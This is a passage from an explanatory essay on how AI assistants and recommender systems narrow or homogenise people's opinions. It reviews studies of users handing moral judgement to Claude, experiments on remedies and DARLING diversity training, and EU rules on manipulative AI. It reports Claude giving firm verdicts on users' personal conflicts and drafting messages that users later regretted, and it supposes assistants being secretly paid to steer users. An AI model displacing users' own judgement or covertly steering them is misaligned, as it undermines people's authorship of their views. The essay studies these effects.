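|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps authority | About 1 in 70 |
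| Moderate | Regularly uses Claude to judge right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgement | About 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about 2% of conversations. Severe cases are rare, but at the rate found for them, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have almost 48,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software.

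Users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude often gave a firm verdict when it could have helped them work out what they valued. Users seldom argued with the verdict, and Claude rarely had to press them to accept it. Unlike someone whose email program interrupts her with suggestions, these users chose to ask. But they may not have chosen to adopt Claude's standards along with its answer.

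Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in the main sample in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably departed from the user's own values. They did find that some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me", which is a clear complaint of lost authorship. Such cases of regretted or misaligned action made up only 0.018% of conversations.

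The method detects a distorted value judgement only if the user expresses regret in the same conversation, so it misses the people the sixth premise is about, who feel no regret. It also compares people's judgements with their own deeper values. If those values slowly changed to match Claude's, the judgements would agree with them and the researchers would see nothing wrong. And because the researchers looked at conversations one at a time, they would miss the cumulative effect on a man who asks one small moral question every day for three years.

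The team also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's judgements or actions had actually gone against their values, but this almost follows from the method, because regret was one of the signs. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings.

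People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, the results suggest that satisfaction is a poor test of whether someone has kept her own judgement. The results also matter for training, which often uses people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained to predict such preferences and tested it on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers.

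### What one person loses and what everyone loses

On most of these accounts, a contented user has lost little or nothing if she can still question her opinions and would keep them after learning where they came from. A group of such users may still have lost something. If everyone on the woman's street adopts the worry about small shops and endorses it on reflection, each person's opinion is their own, but nobody is left to mention disabled parking. Residents who have never used an assistant would also hear fewer arguments. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people need opponents to understand even their own side.

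People may also lose some authorship of their opinions without becoming more alike, for example if personal agents secretly steer each person towards a different sponsor's product.

A group's average estimate can become less accurate even when each member's estimate becomes more accurate. Suppose 100 people estimate what percentage of its shoppers a street will lose, and each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average estimate has a typical error of only 1 point.

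Now everyone consults the same assistant. Each person's error has two independent parts, one shared by everyone and one their own, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each person's typical error is now about 5.7 points (the square root of 16 + 16), much smaller than before. But the shared part doesn't cancel when the answers are averaged, so the average has a typical error of about 4 points, four times what it was.

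| | One person's typical error | Typical error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the assistant | 10 | 1.0 |
| Half use it | 10 or 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Everyone uses it | 5.7 | 4.0 |

The numbers are invented, and an assistant with a very small shared error would not cause this harm. The example also applies only to questions with a right answer, and "Should we close the high street?" may not have one. But nobody in the group has a reason to stop using the assistant, because each person is better informed with it.

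## What has been tried to reduce the effect

Few people will give up a helpful assistant for the sake of the group, so the remedies researchers have tested change how people use suggestion systems or what the systems suggest. Warnings would be the easiest remedy, but they didn't reduce the effect in the *Science Advances* experiments. Röttger and colleagues also found that warnings didn't make writers edit AI text more often.

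### Thinking first and checking more

Suggestions often reach writers before they have finished a thought, so one remedy is to have them write down their own view first. *Timing Matters* (2025) tested this with 60 people who had to support a claim, such as "daytime sleepiness increases the risk of certain illnesses." Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the rest had to write three ideas of their own before opening it. The second group's ideas overlapped less with GPT-4's, with an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the first group.

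Much of this difference was almost inevitable, because people in the second group submitted 5.6 ideas on average and three of those couldn't have come from GPT-4. Comparing only the ideas people added after opening GPT-4 would be more informative. Each person's own ideas were also no more varied than in the first group.

Waiting to use a chatbot seems to help only people who have enough time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. With 30 minutes, people who began without a chatbot wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had one from the start. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. The time people spend on most emails is closer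 to 10 minutes than 30. The essay scores measured how well people reasoned, so they don't show whether anyone's opinion moved towards the chatbot's.

Another approach is to make accepting a suggestion take more effort. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short research proposal and then gave them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. Among the 129 students in the main comparison, some accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why. Those who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. The two groups accepted sound suggestions at similar rates (86% and 81%, respectively).

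This is a large improvement, but the reasons were often superficial, so the pause may have mattered more than the reasoning. Asking for reasons might not work for opinions, because a reasonable worry like "the effect on small shops" contains no error for a student to discover, as a made-up reference does. It could also backfire if people talk themselves into a view that isn't theirs, as they did in the choice-blindness experiments.

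In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) showed writers how much their text overlapped with the AI's. This seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused, but only four people tested it.

### Questions instead of rewrites

A chatbot can also ask questions and leave the writing to the user. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people for new uses for car sensors. Everyone wrote a first idea and then refined it, either alone or with one of four chatbots. One participant suggested using car cameras for video calls. The chatbot pointed out that the cameras also work in low light, and the participant developed the idea into a security system.

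| | Diversity of ideas | Quality | Feeling of ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.343 | 2.68 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.378 | 2.70 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Chatbot that asks questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Chatbot that gives tips | 0.333 | 2.78 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Chatbot that rewrites the idea | 0.309 | 3.11 | 5.03 | 41 |

Ideas were more varied with the questioning chatbot than with the rewriting one, by 0.76 standard deviations. In a second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, the difference was only 0.39, and ideas were less varied with the questioning chatbot than with the ordinary one, by 0.48 standard deviations. The evidence that rewriting makes ideas alike is therefore more consistent than the evidence that questions make them varied. Rewriting also took the least effort and produced the best-rated ideas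 in the first experiment, so users may well prefer it.

The wording of a request also affects how varied the results are. When Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini revise student essays, a simple request for improvement cut the variance in depth of argument by 47%, while a request for counterarguments and rebuttals raised it by 89%. However, the second request also moved the essays further from the students' originals and made their overall structure much more like that of essays the AI had written alone. The extra variety may therefore have come from the model rather than the students.

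### Making answers less alike

People can make their work more distinctive if they have a reason to. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two trials in which half the participants could use a chatbot. They paid some people bonuses for originality and others for technical quality. In the larger trial, 400 people wrote a pitch for a camera. Among those with the chatbot, the originality bonus made pitches more varied on six of seven measures. In the smaller trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and the bonus had no statistically significant effect on variety.

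Even with the originality bonus, people who used AI produced less varied work than people who wrote alone, and everyday writing earns no such bonus. But when story writers consulted the AI several times and kept little of its text, their stories were about as varied as those written without AI. The writers chose how much to keep, so this comparison isn't randomised. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more, so practice alone probably won't solve the problem.

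Users can also ask for variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested this by asking GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for new product ideas. Telling it to draft short ideas and then make them more different from one another helped modestly. Giving it randomly chosen personas also helped. But variety fell sharply when each idea came from a separate session. This is a serious limitation because most people use chatbots in separate sessions. Asking for varied answers is therefore much less useful when many people each want one idea than when one person wants a long list.

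Changing the training could help those twenty people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, developed a method called DARLING. During training, the model writes several answers to the same request, and a second program judges which of them mean the same thing. The reward for each answer is roughly:

Reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning

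Suppose a model writes four equally good jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so it receives two-thirds of the full reward, while the other two jokes receive all of it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested DARLING on a small version of Meta's Llama model. Before the extra training, the model scored 5.28 on a test that counts how many of its answers are really different. Training for quality alone cut the score to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. DARLING also won 55% of quality comparisons on a standard benchmark, against 49% for quality-only training, so variety doesn't have to reduce quality. When asked where to shop for a leather wallet, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. The tests did not examine what people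 do with the answers.

Using several different models may not give people more variety. Röttger and colleagues compared Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT on 29 aspects of how readers saw a writer, such as confidence and political extremity. They found no aspect that two of the models significantly distorted in opposite directions, so switching between them wouldn't cancel the distortions out.

### Showing people the usual answer

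If people could see how common an answer was, they might choose to avoid it. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built a tool that asks a model the same question 12 times and plots the answers on a map to show where they cluster. Users can then move a slider to make the model write something further from its usual answer. The tool does this partly by penalising common phrases and words that a smaller, weaker model would also choose.

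At the strong setting, creative texts were 85% further from the model's usual answer than before, but this distance could increase even if all the texts changed in the same way. The variety among the texts rose much less, from 0.40 to 0.49. In a separate test, doubling the strong setting moved creative texts slightly further from the usual answer but reduced their variety from 0.50 to 0.42. One participant anticipated this problem, asking whether people who relied on AI to avoid the consensus would eventually "reach saturation".

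Sixteen regular AI users rated finished texts without knowing which came from the tool, and found those from the strong setting more useful and coherent than ordinary ones. They saw the map only afterwards. Before anyone explained it, four understood that the Yellow Zone marked common answers, while six thought it marked the best ones. A badly labelled map could therefore make people more conformist. Three participants were sceptical of the whole idea. One called all the texts "absolutely awful", and another wanted to see the map but do the rewriting themselves. With so few participants, the study is more useful for finding faults in the tool's design than for showing that the tool works.

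### Matching a person's full range of tastes

Most remedies so far address sameness between people. The best-known remedy for the narrowing of one person's choices is calibration, which Harald Steck of Netflix proposed in 2018. A calibrated list has the same mix as the user's past choices. If someone picks drama 50% of the time, comedy 30% and horror 20%, a list of ten films would contain five dramas, three comedies and two horror films.

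Steck's method gives each possible list a score:

Score = (1 − λ) × predicted suitability − λ × mismatch

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much calibration matters. For each genre, the program divides the genre's share of the man's past choices by its share of the list, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the genre's share of his past choices. It then adds up these values to get the mismatch, which is 0.34 bits for a list of eight dramas, one comedy and one horror film, and zero for the calibrated list.

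In tests on past film ratings, Steck found that recommendation lists could become much better calibrated with little loss of accuracy. In 2025, Spotify researchers reported that a version of calibration that also considered context, such as the time of day, increased engagement with the service's home page, especially with podcasts. Neither result shows that people's tastes stay broader over the years. Calibration also matches recommendations to what a person chose in the past, so if an earlier recommender had narrowed a viewer's choices to drama, a calibrated list would preserve the narrowing.

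Calibration does avoid the trade-off in the film example, where personalised suggestions narrowed each person's range and generic ones made people more alike.

Adding randomness can hide one of the two problems without solving it. The generic system in that example cut the total variance from 10 to 5.5. If it then added random variation with a variance of 4.5 to every choice, the total would return to 10, but people's average tastes would remain just as close together. A researcher who recorded one film per person would wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked perfectly.

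The problem is worse with opinions. An assistant could randomly suggest small shops to one resident and disabled parking to another. Residents would usefully discuss more concerns, but the one who uses a wheelchair might get the suggestion about shops, while someone who had never thought about parking wrote to the council about it. Residents must start from what they know and care about to produce a range of considered views.

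### What European law requires

Two European Union laws come close to the subject. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. A system falls under the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
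- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The mail program that suggested "the effect on small shops" fails most of these tests. The suggestion was visible, the program offered it because it was a likely continuation, and a letter to the council about shops hardly counts as significant harm. An assistant that a shopkeepers' association had secretly paid to mention shops would come much closer to meeting the first test, but the harm would still be difficult to prove.

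The Act doesn't exclude slow change in principle, because its preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. The preamble also explains that a provider need not have intended the harm. But people can become more alike without any manipulative technique or any single decision that a court could identify. It is also hard to say whom the software has harmed if a million people each write a slightly more conventional letter.

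Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system, such as a feed, that isn't based on profiling. That version doesn't have to be the default. The rule doesn't cover autocomplete in a mail program, because email falls outside the law's definition of an online platform.

Turning off profiling stops a feed from adapting to a user model, so it addresses the fourth premise quite directly. It may not undo earlier effects, since people who switched off X's algorithm showed no detectable change in their opinions. It could also make the fifth premise more likely to be true. When TikTok introduced its non-profiled feed in 2023, it said the feed would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world, much like the generic system in the film example.
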